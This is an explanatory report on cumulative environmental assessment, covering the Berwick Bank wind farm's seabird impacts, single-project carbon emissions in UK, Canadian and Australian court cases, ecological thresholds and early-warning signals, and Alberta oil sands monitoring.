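Berwick Bank would have up to 307 turbines off south-east Scotland, near some of Britain's most important seabird colonies. In their assessment, the Scottish ministers estimated up to about 4,100 bird deaths a year across five species. At St Abb's Head, the modelled population ratio for kittiwakes was 0.375, meaning the colony would be less than half the size it would otherwise have been.

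The ministers appear to have applied the ratios consistently. They found that Berwick Bank alone would harm each population with a ratio below 0.9, and they could not rule out that it alone would harm those with ratios between 0.905 and 0.922. For most of the populations with ratios closer to 1, they found harm only in combination with other projects, which an assessment of Berwick Bank alone would have missed. These populations included the gannets of the Forth Islands and the kittiwakes of Flamborough and Filey, which Ørsted's towers are meant to help.

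Yet the ministers approved it on 31 July 2025. To decide whether there was an alternative, they defined the project's purpose as generating large amounts of offshore wind power in Scottish waters, with a contribution before 2030. That ruled out wind farms in England or abroad. They also declined to consider speeding up farms that already had consent, because nobody could be sure these would be built. The Scottish Seabird Centre's *Phasing Variation Application by Berwick Bank Wind Farm* (2026) argues that less harmful sites exist.

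The ministers had a serious argument for urgency, since climate change also harms seabirds and Britain was behind on its wind targets. But they reasoned that "all viable projects are necessary and urgent". By that reasoning, no wind farm is an alternative to another, so officials can no longer choose the less harmful ones as they did in 2012. Under current UK national policy, too, a project in a different location is unlikely to count as an alternative.

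The third condition, compensation, caused more trouble. The developer, SSE Renewables, proposed closing a sandeel fishery to leave more food for the birds, killing rats on two islands, and posting a warden at a kittiwake colony. It also proposed halving a traditional harvest of up to 2,000 gannet chicks a year. The table compares the predicted losses with the company's own estimates of the benefits, with and without the fishery closure.

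| Species | Birds killed per year (upper estimate) | Birds gained, according to the company | Gain without the sandeel closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guillemot | 2,808 | 867 | 467 |
| Kittiwake | 815 | 779 | 157 |
| Gannet | 261 | 258 | 258 |
| Razorbill | 154 | 406 | 165 |
| Puffin | 66 | 1,680 | 58 |

Even on the company's figures, the compensation package was insufficient for guillemots, kittiwakes and gannets. The government's scientists had very low confidence in the sandeel closure, because long-term Scottish studies indicate that sandeel numbers depend mainly on environmental conditions, not fishing. They also doubted most of the other estimates. The chief scientific adviser for marine matters agreed after a review with an outside panel, and ministers accepted that the compensation was insufficient.

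The ministers forbade construction until they had approved a better compensation plan. The condition is binding, but they had declared the public interest overriding before anyone had shown that adequate compensation was possible. They also noted that the UK and Scottish governments were preparing to change the law to allow broader kinds of compensation.

The project has since won a public subsidy, in January 2026, according to the Scottish Seabird Centre's *Berwick Bank Offshore Windfarm*. The developer, SSE Renewables, then applied to build in phases, with three separate compensation plans. The centre objected that the developer would become more committed to the project with each phase, while compensation for later phases remained unsettled. Phasing could let officials check the first phase's effects before allowing the second, but the centre found no commitment to do this in the proposal.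 The bird charity RSPB says on its campaign page *Stop Berwick Bank!* that SSE Renewables will soon present its compensation plan.

Berwick Bank may also make later approvals harder. The Scottish Wildlife Trust warned that the project's cumulative impact could put other wind farms at risk. When the Scottish ministers assessed another project, Caledonia North, they could not rule out combined harm to kittiwakes at three sites, so they had to consider the exception again, according to the Marine Directorate's *Derogation assessment Caledonia North Offshore Wind Farm*. All three sites are also on Berwick Bank's list.

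### Why people dispute the totals

Developers complain that the cumulative totals of predicted bird deaths are too high. One reason is that assessors often count the capacity a neighbouring farm has permission to build instead of the capacity it built. Dudgeon had consent for 560 megawatts, but its owners built 402. Counting the full consent adds predicted tern deaths from turbines that were not built, which leaves less room for the next applicant. Officials could fix this by legally reducing a consent once construction ends. Until they do, an assessor has some reason to count turbines that the owner could still add.

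Caution can also compound within the estimate for a single wind farm, before the estimates are added together. If an assessor sets the number of birds, the share displaced and the share that die each at 1.5 times the most likely value, the estimated number of deaths is almost 3.4 times what the most likely values would give. The Berwick Bank figures are upper values for this reason, and the expected number of deaths is lower.

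Conservationists worry more that the totals omit important pressures on seabirds. The test covers plans and projects, so disease and climate change are treated only as background conditions, and assessors commonly treat existing fishing the same way. Yet SSE Renewables ranked poor food supply and extreme weather as the top pressures on seabirds.

Bird flu shows how large the omitted part can be. The Scottish Seabird Centre reports that the gannet colony on Bass Rock, in the Forth Islands, is 30% smaller than in 2014, a loss of potentially 45,000 birds. At the predicted upper rate of 256 a year, the Berwick Bank wind farm would take about 175 years to kill that many. Those deaths would still add to the colony's losses each year while it recovers, which may take almost two decades.

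Better monitoring would settle some of these disputes, but dead birds fall into the sea, so researchers cannot count carcasses as they might under turbines on land. Researchers monitored the Thanet wind farm off Kent with cameras and radar from 2014 to 2016 and recorded six collisions. Such studies help to correct the avoidance rates but cannot show how many displaced birds starve elsewhere, a question that matters most for guillemots. Colony counts cannot show this either, because a wind farm's effect of a few per cent over decades could not be distinguished from changes caused by food, weather and disease.

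### The Marine Recovery Fund

In December 2025 the UK government responded by launching the Marine Recovery Fund, a voluntary scheme in which developers pay the environment department, Defra, to carry out compensation measures for several wind farms at once. Developers choose from a library of approved measures. According to Defra's *Marine Recovery Fund* guidance, the fund is open to projects in English and Welsh waters. Defra has been working with the Scottish Government on a separate fund for Scotland.

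The fund is meant to speed up consents and make compensation more effective. It should improve compensation, because a government can restore habitat or control predators on a scale that one company cannot. A conservationist quoted in Envirotec's *Marine Recovery Fund aims to boost nature and offshore wind development* (2025) welcomed it for that reason, while noting that 62% of UK seabird species are in decline. But pooling money does not create evidence that a measure works. According to Public Sector Executive, the fund is also meant to enable up to 19 gigawatts of wind power, which is more than four times the capacity of Berwick Bank. If officials approve that much capacity because of measures that later fail, the losses will be correspondingly larger.

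Compensation could keep the total harm within a limit if it reliably added as many birds as the turbines killed, and did so in time. So far, the evidence does not show that it does this for kittiwakes or guillemots. Even if it did, it would protect the network of sites but not necessarily the damaged colony. In practice, compensation has allowed ministers to exceed the limit that the in-combination test identified, even though its benefits may never arrive.

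If the compensation failed, officials would have few ways to get back within the limit. They can order more nesting towers or other measures, but these may fail for the same reasons. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Review of consents for major infrastructure projects* explains that UK law requires ministers to review some existing consents and to "affirm, modify or revoke" them. That duty applies mainly to projects approved before a site gained its protection, so empty nesting towers would not trigger it.

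## Single projects and the global carbon budget

Carbon dioxide emissions are easier to add up than the seabirds a group of wind farms will kill, a number British officials cannot be sure of. Carbon dioxide lasts for centuries and mixes throughout the atmosphere, so a tonne from a Scottish gas field warms the planet as much as a tonne from an Australian coal mine. Warming is also roughly proportional to the total that people have emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, estimates about 0.45°C of warming for every trillion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C.

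A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming reaches a chosen limit. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes. At the current rate of 43.3 billion tonnes a year, that would last about three and a half years. The UN Environment Programme already considers a temporary breach of 1.5°C "inevitable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The budget for a higher limit, such as 2°C, is larger.

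In the stream example, the first withdrawal did no harm, but even the first project to emit carbon dioxide does some, because each tonne adds about the same amount of warming regardless of the order of the projects. An assessor can therefore estimate the warming from one project without knowing any other developer's plans.

### The warming from one gas field

Abram, Maher and colleagues, in *Quantifying the regional to global climate impacts of individual fossil fuel projects* (2025), made this estimate for Scarborough, a gas project off north-west Australia. Producing, processing and burning its gas would emit 876 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over the project's life, or 0.876 billion. The calculation takes one line:

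0.876 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45°C ≈ 0.0004°C

The likely range of warming is 0.00024°C to 0.00055°C, too small for any thermometer to detect. The project's developer had described its emissions as "negligible" and impossible to link to climate change. Abram and colleagues reply that an effect too small to measure can still be calculated, and that it is easier to grasp when multiplied across billions of people. Each degree of warming would expose about an additional 13.8% of a world population of 9.5 billion to unprecedented heat, so Scarborough's contribution would expose about 516,000 people.

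Their other estimates are less certain. They attribute 484 extra heat deaths in Europe by 2100 to the project, but milder winters would prevent some deaths from cold. The net estimate is 118 extra deaths, with a range from 161 fewer to 851 more. All of these figures are based on the emissions from Scarborough's gas. They equal the effect of approving the project only if no other fuel would have replaced the gas.

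Scarborough's emissions equal about a week of the world's emissions, and 0.6% of the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C. At that rate, 171 projects of the same size would exhaust the budget. Both comparisons are accurate, but a developer will prefer the comparison with a week of emissions because it makes the project look smaller.

### The "drop in the ocean" argument

Developers who call their emissions negligible are making an argument with three premises:

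1. The project's emissions are a tiny share of the global total.
2. A share that small makes no significant difference to the climate.
3. Officials should refuse a project on environmental grounds only if its effects are significant.

It follows that they should not refuse the project because of climate change. The first premise is usually true, and the third is close to the law in some countries. The second depends heavily on what the assessor compares the emissions with. Shell's *Jackdaw Scope 3 Emissions Assessment* (2025) calculated that burning the fuel from Jackdaw, a gas field in the North Sea, would produce at most 0.020% of global emissions in 2030. Measured against the United Kingdom's target for that year, the share was 1.89%, almost a hundred times larger. Shell judged the emissions "not significant" on either scale. An objector pointed out in *Jackdaw Public Representations combined*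 that, according to the regulator's guidance, a comparison with global emissions is not meaningful on its own.

The reply to this argument is that small sources together use up the carbon budget, since nearly every source is a small share of total emissions. If officials excuse each source for being small, they excuse nearly all emissions, and the total will exceed any limit they set. A project's small share is therefore not a sufficient reason to approve it.

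This reply is sound, but it doesn't show that officials should refuse every project. Kruger, in *The Canadian Environmental Assessment Act and Global Climate Change* (2009), asks whether the size of the problem means that every contribution must count as significant. If so, calling a contribution significant would no longer help officials tell projects apart. A better test is to compare a project's harm with its benefits, which are usually small on a global scale too. For example, a gas field that causes only a thousandth of the world's harm from gas should not be excused for that reason, because it also supplies only a thousandth of the world's gas.

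Opponents of new fields sometimes make the same mistake about a country's gas supply, which is also a sum of small contributions. Cave (2026), in *Jackdaw Gas Field*, a briefing for the campaign group Uplift, argues that Jackdaw would make no meaningful difference to energy security because it would meet only 2% of British gas demand.

### The claim that another producer would supply the fuel

The substitution argument is more serious, because it denies that the project adds to the total at all. It also has three premises:

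1. Refusing the project would not reduce demand for the fuel.
2. Other producers would therefore supply the same amount.
3. Their fuel would cause at least as much warming.

The first two are rarely fully true. Losing a source of supply raises the price, which leads other producers to sell more and consumers to use less. Suppose that for each 1% rise in price, other producers supply 0.6% more and consumers use 0.3% less. Consumption then falls by 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.6), or a third, of the lost supply, and other producers replace the remaining two-thirds. With these invented figures and equally polluting replacements, refusing Scarborough would prevent about 290 million tonnes of emissions instead of 876 million, and avoid about 0.00013°C of warming.

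Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that oil emissions are on course to fall by 1.9% in 2026, largely because of the Iran conflict and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Other producers evidently have not replaced all the missing oil. They would probably replace more of a cancelled field's output, since they would have years to prepare.

The third premise can be true. The British energy secretary said that Jackdaw would help to minimise the use of "imported higher emission fuels". If those imports caused 20% more emissions per unit of energy than Jackdaw's gas, approving the field would lower global emissions only if imports would otherwise have replaced more than 83% of its output (1 ÷ 1.2). If they would have replaced two-thirds, approval would raise global emissions by a fifth of the field's own emissions. The effect also depends on whether the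 gas displaces coal, which is dirtier, or wind power, which is much cleaner.

Substitution is thus a legitimate reason to reduce an estimate, but a developer needs evidence for the size of the reduction. Officials should also be wary of accepting the argument from every applicant, because each may be counting on supplies from other developers who are using the same argument to get approved.

### Dividing a budget that nobody has allocated

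An official who rejects both arguments still has to decide which projects fit within a global carbon budget of 150 billion tonnes. The Paris Agreement lets countries set their own targets and does not divide the budget among them.

Australia's share of the carbon budget depends heavily on the rule used to divide it. Australia has about one in 300 of the world's people, so an equal share per person would give it 0.5 billion tonnes. It produces about 1% of the world's fossil emissions, so a share based on current emissions would be 1.5 billion tonnes. A third rule might give less to countries that grew rich by burning fossil fuels. Scarborough alone would exceed the equal per-person share and use more than half of the share based on current emissions. But buyers abroad will burn much of the gas, and the usual accounting rules count those emissions against the importing countries.

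A country with its own legal limit has a firmer standard. The British government approved Jackdaw partly because the field would not prevent the country from meeting its carbon limits. This test is easy to pass because officials can always assume that other sectors will cut their emissions further. Fifty-three fields of Jackdaw's size could each pass it, even though together they would use up the entire national target for 2030. Abram and colleagues add that national limits shrink over time, so a project with steady emissions takes up a growing share. They recommend comparing a project's emissions with the limit for each year of its life.

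### Kearl

The small-contribution argument came before a Canadian court in a case about Kearl, an oil sands mine that Imperial Oil proposed in Alberta. The company expected the mine to emit 3.7 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, equal to the emissions of 800,000 cars and about 0.5% of Canada's total. In 2007 a review panel concluded that the mine was not likely to cause significant environmental harm.

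Environmental groups sued, and in March 2008 the Federal Court ruled that the panel had not explained how emissions on that scale could be insignificant. Kruger calls this the first Canadian ruling that a project's unmitigated greenhouse gas emissions could be significant. The court ordered the panel to explain its conclusion. In May, the panel responded that there was "very little evidence" that the emissions would cause significant harm, and relied on Imperial Oil's compliance with Alberta's intensity targets. These targets limit emissions relative to output, so total emissions can still rise as production grows.

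The panel did not change its conclusion, and the government approved Kearl again in June, three months after the ruling. The mine opened in 2013.

### Finch, Jackdaw and Rosebank

Assessors of oil and gas projects in the United Kingdom used to count the emissions from extracting the fuel but leave out the much larger emissions from burning it. Sarah Finch, a local campaigner, challenged Surrey County Council's approval of oil wells at Horse Hill over this omission. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled, by three judges to two, that the approval was unlawful. The court held that burning the oil was an inevitable result of extracting it, so the assessor had to count those emissions as an effect of the project. The council could still approve the wells again after a full assessment. The operator stopped production that October.

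The ruling also helped end plans for a coal mine at Whitehaven in Cumbria. The developer had argued that its coal would replace American coal and so cause no net increase in emissions. The High Court cancelled the permission in September 2024, partly because the government had not dealt properly with this claim, and the company withdrew its application the following year.

Larger projects were already under way offshore. The offshore environmental regulator, OPRED (2022), rejected a first version of Jackdaw in 2021 but accepted a revised one the next year, finding no significant environmental effects. Greenpeace and Uplift challenged the approvals of Jackdaw and of Rosebank, a much larger oil field west of Shetland. After *Finch*, the government chose not to defend the approvals (Institute for Government, *Jackdaw and Rosebank*). In January 2025, Scotland's Court of Session decided the cases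 together and ruled both approvals unlawful (*Petitions by Greenpeace Limited and Uplift for judicial review*, 2025). It let construction continue while officials reconsidered the approvals, but allowed no production.

By November 2025 Shell had spent more than £1 billion on Jackdaw and said the project was about 90% complete. A refusal would have wasted most of that money, so the government had a much stronger reason to approve the project than it would have had in 2022. According to Hilson (2026, *Waiting or Pushing?*), the energy secretary agreed to the project on 19 October 2026. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero announced that gas would flow from the end of that month (*Jackdaw gas field gets green light*, 2026). The climate scientist Kevin Anderson objected that the approval contradicts the government's climate commitments (Anderson 2026, *Jackdaw*).

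The British government has not yet decided whether to approve the Rosebank oilfield. The field would produce about 70,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day, and one of its owners expected approval by the end of 2026, according to MarineLink's *British Government Approval for Rosebank Oilfield Expected by End of Year* (2026). Politics Home's *Government Taking 'Extra Time' To Get Rosebank Decision Right, Says PM* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had promised a decision "soon". Three days later, International Business Times UK's *Rosebank Oil Field Decision Faces 2027 Delay As Labour Split Deepens* (2026) reported that the decision might be delayed until the new year.

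*Finch* required assessors to count far more of the emissions and delayed both offshore fields, but so far it has not stopped either. Under *Seven County*, by contrast, US agencies reviewing a railway or pipeline need not study emissions from separate projects that produce or burn the fuel.

### Australian coal

Two Australian courts went further and considered whether a mine should go ahead at all. In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), Chief Judge Brian Preston of the New South Wales Land and Environment Court refused the Rocky Hill coal mine. The developer argued that other mines would supply the coal if Rocky Hill didn't, and that cuts elsewhere could offset the emissions. Preston found inadequate evidence for the first claim and no specific plan for the offsets. He also held that the mine's small share of global emissions did not justify approving it, because many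 local decisions together determine the total.

In 2022 the president of Queensland's Land Court, Fleur Kingham, recommended refusing Waratah Coal's Galilee mine. Burning its coal would have released 1.58 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 1% of today's remaining carbon budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C. She too rejected the substitution argument, and the state refused the mine an environmental permit in 2023.

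Neither case shows that emissions alone will stop a mine. Preston said that Rocky Hill's effects on the landscape and the nearby community were enough to refuse it, and that climate change was a further reason. Kingham also relied on human rights and on damage to a nature refuge.

Australia's federal government accepted the arguments that Preston and Kingham had rejected. In 2023 the environment minister, Tanya Plibersek, decided that emissions from expanding the Narrabri and Mount Pleasant coal mines did not need further assessment as a threat to protected species and places, because they would add very little to global warming and other coal would probably be burned instead if the mines did not expand. An environmental group sued, but the Full Federal Court upheld the decisions in May 2024. The judges remarked that the national environment law, which Parliament has since reformed, was poorly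 suited to climate change. Plibersek approved both expansions that September.

Mount Pleasant also needed approval from New South Wales, which the state's planning commission had given in 2022. A local group challenged the approval, and in July 2025 the state's Court of Appeal found that the commission had made a legal error by considering the mine's emissions, including those from burning its coal overseas, but not how the resulting climate change would affect the area around the mine. The judges did not accept that the link between the mine and local harm was too remote to consider. They sent the case back to the Land and Environment Court to decide what should happen to the approval.

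## Whether ecological thresholds can be found in time

Critics of project-level assessment want limits on the total stress on a region's rivers and herds, similar to the 1.5°C limit on global warming. Governments chose that limit, because warming rises roughly in proportion to emissions and climate science therefore does not determine the point at which emissions should stop. Many critics hope that ecologists can find thresholds to use as limits. If a fish population copes below a certain level of stress and collapses above it, that level is an obvious place for a limit, but scientists have to find it before development reaches it.

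### Three meanings of "threshold"

A natural threshold is a feature of the ecosystem, like the minimum flow in the stream example. Groffman, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Ecological Thresholds*, cite Florida Bay, a shallow estuary that changed abruptly in the early 1990s from clear water and seagrass to cloudy water and algal blooms.

A statistical breakpoint is a feature of a curve fitted to data. *Density-Dependent Response of Alpine Meadows to Plateau Zokor Disturbance* relates the condition of Tibetan grassland to the number of mounds dug by zokors, which are burrowing rodents. The researchers fitted three models, two of which did about equally well, and averaged the breakpoints of those two to get a "management threshold" of 166 new mounds per hectare. Their index of grassland degradation rose with the number of mounds up to that density and fell beyond it. This change of direction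 may be real, but it does not show that a meadow with 167 new mounds per hectare would collapse or be unable to recover.

A policy limit is a decision about how much change to allow. European "critical loads" for air pollution rest partly on such decisions and partly on measurement. For forests on lime-rich soil, the critical load is about 15–20 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year, because more would change the plants on the forest floor. Scientists can measure that change, but deciding that it matters is a policy judgment.

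Confusing these meanings can do harm. Several scientists suggested that streams deteriorate sharply once roads, roofs and other hard surfaces cover 10–15% of the watershed. But Groffman and colleagues report that many later studies found that the number of species declines in a straight line as hard surfaces spread. If a planner had allowed paving up to 10%, believing that streams were safe below that level, the streams would have lost species from the start.

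### Why an abrupt shift can look like a smooth decline

Suppose that two lakes each hold 1,000 fish when nobody is fishing. In Lake A the fish breed, and a population of *N* grows by 0.4*N*(1 − *N*/1,000) a year. Lake B depends on fish arriving from a river, which each year make up 30% of the gap between *N* and 1,000. If anglers take *H* fish a year, each population settles where its growth equals the catch:

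Lake A: *N* = 500 × (1 + √(1 − *H*/100))

Lake B: *N* = 1,000 − *H*/0.3

| Annual catch | Fish in Lake A | Fish in Lake B | Recovery time in Lake A (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 887 | 867 | 3.2 |
| 80 | 724 | 733 | 5.6 |
| 90 | 658 | 700 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 500 | 667 | No recovery |
| 110 | 0 | 633 | – |

A biologist who can count the fish to within 10% could not tell the lakes apart until the catch reached 100, the most Lake A can sustain. At a catch of 110, Lake B loses about 33 more fish, while Lake A eventually loses all its fish. Even then, Lake A loses only about ten fish in the first year and takes about 20 years to empty.

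The last column gives the time that Lake A needs to make up about two-thirds of a small loss, for example from disease. This time lengthens as the catch approaches 100, while in Lake B it stays at 3.3 years. Ecologists call the lengthening "critical slowing down". The more slowly a population recovers, the more closely each count resembles the one before, and the larger the fluctuations become. Analysts therefore look for both patterns in monitoring data as possible early warning signals.

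### What thousands of field results show

If thresholds were common and easy to locate, they should appear in the many field data that already exist. In *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*, Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2020) looked for them in 4,601 results from field experiments and observational studies, grouped into 36 sets. A typical result compares plant growth on fertilised and untreated land.

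They ran three tests on each set. In 23 sets, the response changed as the pressure increased. In eight, the spread of responses also changed, as it would if some ecosystems had crossed a threshold and others had not. Only three of those eight actually fitted that pattern: the effects of land-use change on mammals, of warming on corals, and of fertiliser on soil microbes. No set passed the third test, which was for responses that fell into two separate groups and would suggest two alternative states of the ecosystem.

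Hillebrand and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that thresholds are rare. When they ran the tests on simulated data with built-in thresholds, moderate random variation often hid them. Combining data from different ecosystems can hide thresholds too. If ten lakes each collapse at a different level of pollution, their pooled results look like a gradual decline. The study also excluded research on single species, so it provides little evidence about the caribou herds and fish populations that assessors often choose as valued components.

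The study is strong evidence against a general threshold that an official could take from a handbook. It also undermines the idea that weak pressure is safe, because some responses were very large even at the lowest pressures.

Lade, Wang-Erlandsson and colleagues (2021) replied in *Empirical pressure-response relations can benefit assessment of safe operating spaces* that extensive evidence shows thresholds in particular ecosystems. In their *Reply* (2021), Hillebrand and colleagues agreed, but pointed out that a researcher who looks for a threshold and finds none will struggle to publish the result. We therefore cannot tell from a long list of known cases what share of ecosystems have thresholds. Both sides accept that it is hard to predict where the threshold lies in a specific place, so their disagreement matters less for permit decisions than it might seem.

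Newer reviews have not settled how strong the evidence is. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) reports evidence of tipping in several important ecosystems, from both observations and models. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025) describes the empirical evidence as scant. Harper, Carrier-Belleau and colleagues (2026), in *Gaps in tipping points research across freshwater, marine, and terrestrial ecosystems*, list 18 priority research questions, including how to identify what drives an ecosystem towards a tipping point.

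### Whether warnings come early enough

In 2009, Reinette Biggs, Stephen Carpenter and William Brock used a model of a lake fishery to test whether a warning would leave time to act. Large predatory fish dominate the lake at first, but smaller fish that eat the predators' young can take over. This shift can happen when anglers catch too many predators or when homeowners clear the shoreline of the fallen trees where young predators hide.

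Managers had much more time to respond to overfishing than to habitat loss. *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (Environmental Research Web, 2009) reports that cutting the catch could still prevent a permanent change ten years into the shift, whereas habitat restoration had to start at least 45 years before the shift began. *Turning back from the brink* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2010) explains that the warning signals rose strongly only once the shift was under way, so they were useful against overfishing but usually came too late for habitat loss.

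These figures come from one model and will not hold for every lake, but the reasoning applies more generally, including to Lake A. After 14 years with a catch of 110, the lake still has about 300 fish, and cutting the catch below 84 would let them recover faster than anyone could replace mature trees.

In real ecosystems, the signals have a mixed record. *Science at Risk* (2025) reports that changes in whales' body size, combined with catch records, suggest warnings were detectable up to 40 years before whale populations collapsed in the twentieth century. But researchers found those signals when they already knew the populations had collapsed. *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* tested several indicators on monitoring data from before a major shift in the central Baltic Sea. Some gave clear warnings and others gave weak ones or none, which is little help to a manager who has to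 choose one beforehand.

A fair test of early warning signals also has to include ecosystems that did not collapse. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, used long plankton records from nine lakes. They examined plant and animal plankton separately, which gave 18 cases, and found the kind of transition that the signals should precede in only four. Most indicators predicted no better than chance. The best group of methods was right about 71% of the time on yearly data, but the margin of error included 50%.

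One version of a machine-learning model detected 92% of the approaching transitions in monthly data, but correctly classified only 20% of the records that were not approaching one. The lake data contained 44 records that were approaching a transition and 242 that were not. At those rates, the model would raise about 40 true alarms and 194 false ones, so about five in six alarms would be false. That might be acceptable if a false alarm led only to an extra survey, but not if it led an official to refuse a mine.

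A test on honey bees had a similar result. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, found the expected trends in hive temperatures, but the trends did little to distinguish colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature distinguished them slightly better. In simulations, all the indicators became statistically significant with 10,000 days of data, or more than 27 years, but colonies infested with mites can collapse in one or two years.

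More data would help with some of these problems. *Signatures of the collapse and incipient recovery of an overexploited marine ecosystem* did not test for rising variance in one overfished ecosystem because there were too few years of data from before the collapse. Other problems would remain. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, note that a sudden shock can tip an ecosystem without any slowing down, that the same signals can precede more gradual changes, and that even a correct signal does not show when the shift will come.

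### Limits without a known threshold

Lade and colleagues argue that officials can set a limit without basing it on a natural threshold. They can use how much an ecosystem has varied in the past, the catch it can sustain, or expert judgement about acceptable change. Where scientists suspect a threshold but can't locate it, officials can set the limit a cautious distance below its likely range.

Suppose biologists know only that the largest catch Lake A can sustain is somewhere between 80 and 120, with every value equally likely. A limit of 80 then carries no risk of collapse, a limit of 84 carries a 10% risk, and a limit of 100 carries a 50% risk. The biologists can supply these figures without knowing the threshold. The public and its representatives should decide how much risk to take, and they can do so before anyone applies for a permit.

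In 1994, the hydrologist Robert Ziemer objected that people often want such limits so that an activity can continue unhindered until it reaches them, and that a threshold may only mark the point at which "the public becomes adequately alarmed and demands action". In Lake A, that alarm would probably come too late, because the population declines gradually until the catch is already too high.

Hillebrand and colleagues also worry that limits set by policy tend to become targets. When scientists give a range for a sustainable catch, officials often set fishing quotas towards the top of it, and many farmers use as much pesticide as the rules allow. Lade and colleagues cite experiments in which people cooperated to avoid a threshold even when they were unsure where it was. But the participants knew that the threshold existed and what would happen if they crossed it, and officials managing a real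 ecosystem rarely know either.

These are good reasons to distrust a limit that officials present as a scientific finding when it is really a compromise, but weaker reasons to have no limit. Officials who are willing to set quotas too high are unlikely to be more careful without a limit. If they publish the risk along with the limit, outsiders can at least see how much risk they accepted. The limit also needs legal force, or assessors can dismiss cases where it is exceeded, as they did in British Columbia.

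### What a permit writer can know

How much an official can learn about a threshold before a decision is due depends heavily on the valued component. Physical thresholds are the easiest to find. Cottonwoods along rivers in the American West depend on floods that spill over the banks, and an engineer can estimate the flow at which that happens. Heat limits may also be fairly predictable. *Clustered warming tolerances and the nonlinear risks of biodiversity loss* explains that if many species in one place tolerate similar temperatures, scientists may be able to predict a sudden loss from those tolerances alone.

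Thresholds for pollution are harder to find because organisms respond to it differently. *Developing a monitoring and assessment program with diatoms* reports that in Florida's Big Cypress National Preserve, algae favoured by phosphorus increased once the mats they grow in held more than 137 micrograms of phosphorus per gram. Many other measures responded to even small additions, so they showed no safe level.

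For an animal population, biologists can compare many herds or lakes under different amounts of pressure, as Canadian scientists have done for boreal caribou. This gives an estimate of the risk to a typical herd, but not the threshold for a particular one. For a component whose value is cultural, such as a community's hunting, the community can say how much loss is acceptable, but this does not establish how many animals the land will support.

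Whole ecosystems are the least predictable. Possible causes of the shift in Florida Bay included leaking septic systems, drought, water diversions and a lack of hurricanes. Groffman and colleagues warn that finding a threshold often takes years of research at the site, and that the money or time may run out first. Permit decisions rarely allow that much time, but such research can be useful where one agency manages the land for decades. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, forest managers and ecologists built a model together and learned that letting wildfires burn would not be enough to bring back the longleaf pine.

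Even when officials do not know a threshold, they can usually tell how quickly they could remove a project's pressure on an ecosystem. They can cut a fishing quota or a water withdrawal within a season, so a late warning may still be useful. Roads, dams and lakeside houses stay for decades, so officials have to choose a limit before they approve the first one.

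## Long-term regional monitoring and its use in decisions

A limit on the total stress on a region is useful only if someone measures how close the region is to it. Regional monitoring programmes sample the same rivers, air and wildlife for years, regardless of which company caused a change. They can also supply the baselines that individual developers lack. Alberta's oil sands are a good test of whether this monitoring changes what governments permit, because companies have mined there since 1967, scientists have run large monitoring programmes since the 1970s, and government auditors have examined the monitoring several times.

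### Five mines and the same missing data

*Assessing cumulative environmental effects of oil sands projects* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, October 2011), a report by Canada's environment commissioner, Scott Vaughan, examined federal reviews of five large oil sands mining projects. The projects were assessed between 1999 and 2007, the last of them Kearl. Throughout that period, federal scientists told assessors and review panels that data on cumulative effects were lacking.

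Many of the gaps persisted from one project to the next. In 1999 Environment Canada, the federal environment department, warned that scientists knew little about the region's wildlife populations or their movements, and recommended a thorough monitoring programme. Five years later it still lacked information on how animals migrated through the forest. In 2006 and 2007 it noted that developers could not assess regional effects on old-growth forest and birds because the habitat maps were incomplete. The fisheries department said in 2006 that it lacked the information on water withdrawals needed to assess their combined effect. AFP's *Oil sands environmental impact unknown* (2011) reported Vaughan as saying that "little was done for almost a decade" to close many of the gaps, and that poorly informed decisions followed.

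The government could easily have filled some of these gaps through the terms of reference, which officials give the developer before each assessment to list the information it must supply. The 2011 audit found that these terms stayed the same from project to project, even after federal scientists had identified what was missing. Environment Canada sometimes complained that the final terms did not reflect its comments, and the auditors could not confirm that the federal assessment agency had dealt with the complaints.

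All five projects received approval. The audit is strong evidence that governments decided without data they knew they needed, but it does not show that better data would have changed the decisions. The auditors did not examine the review panels or the provincial government. In 2013 the panel for the Jackpine expansion had enough information to find significant cumulative effects and still approved the mine.

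### Programmes that came and went

The data were missing despite a long series of monitoring programmes. *The Value-Added of Environmental Monitoring for Cumulative Effects Management and Decision-Making* (Cronmiller, 2017) reviews these programmes. The federal and Alberta governments began the first comprehensive one in 1975 with a budget of $17 million, and it produced about 200 research reports. They ended it because they assumed the oil sands industry was unlikely to expand further, though administrative and budget disputes may have contributed. Oil sands production doubled between 2000 and 2011.

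From 1991 to 1996 the Northern River Basins Study examined water quality, flow and fish in the Peace, Athabasca and Slave basins, on a budget of $12.3 million. It recommended an integrated monitoring programme coordinated by scientific experts, but governments largely failed to act on its advice about monitoring. They did act on its call for an agreement on managing the wider Mackenzie River basin, and signed one in 1997. That agreement covers how governments share rivers and sets no conditions on any mine.

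Oil companies then paid for the Regional Aquatics Monitoring Program, which sampled rivers and lakes in the region from 1997 to 2012. Its reports described the industry's effects as negligible. In 2009 and 2010 independent scientists found contaminants in snow and in the Athabasca River that the programme could not detect. Expert reviewers later concluded that it could not detect regional trends or cumulative effects either. Monitoring this weak can give the false reassurance that Duinker and Greig feared from assessments.

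### The joint programme since 2012

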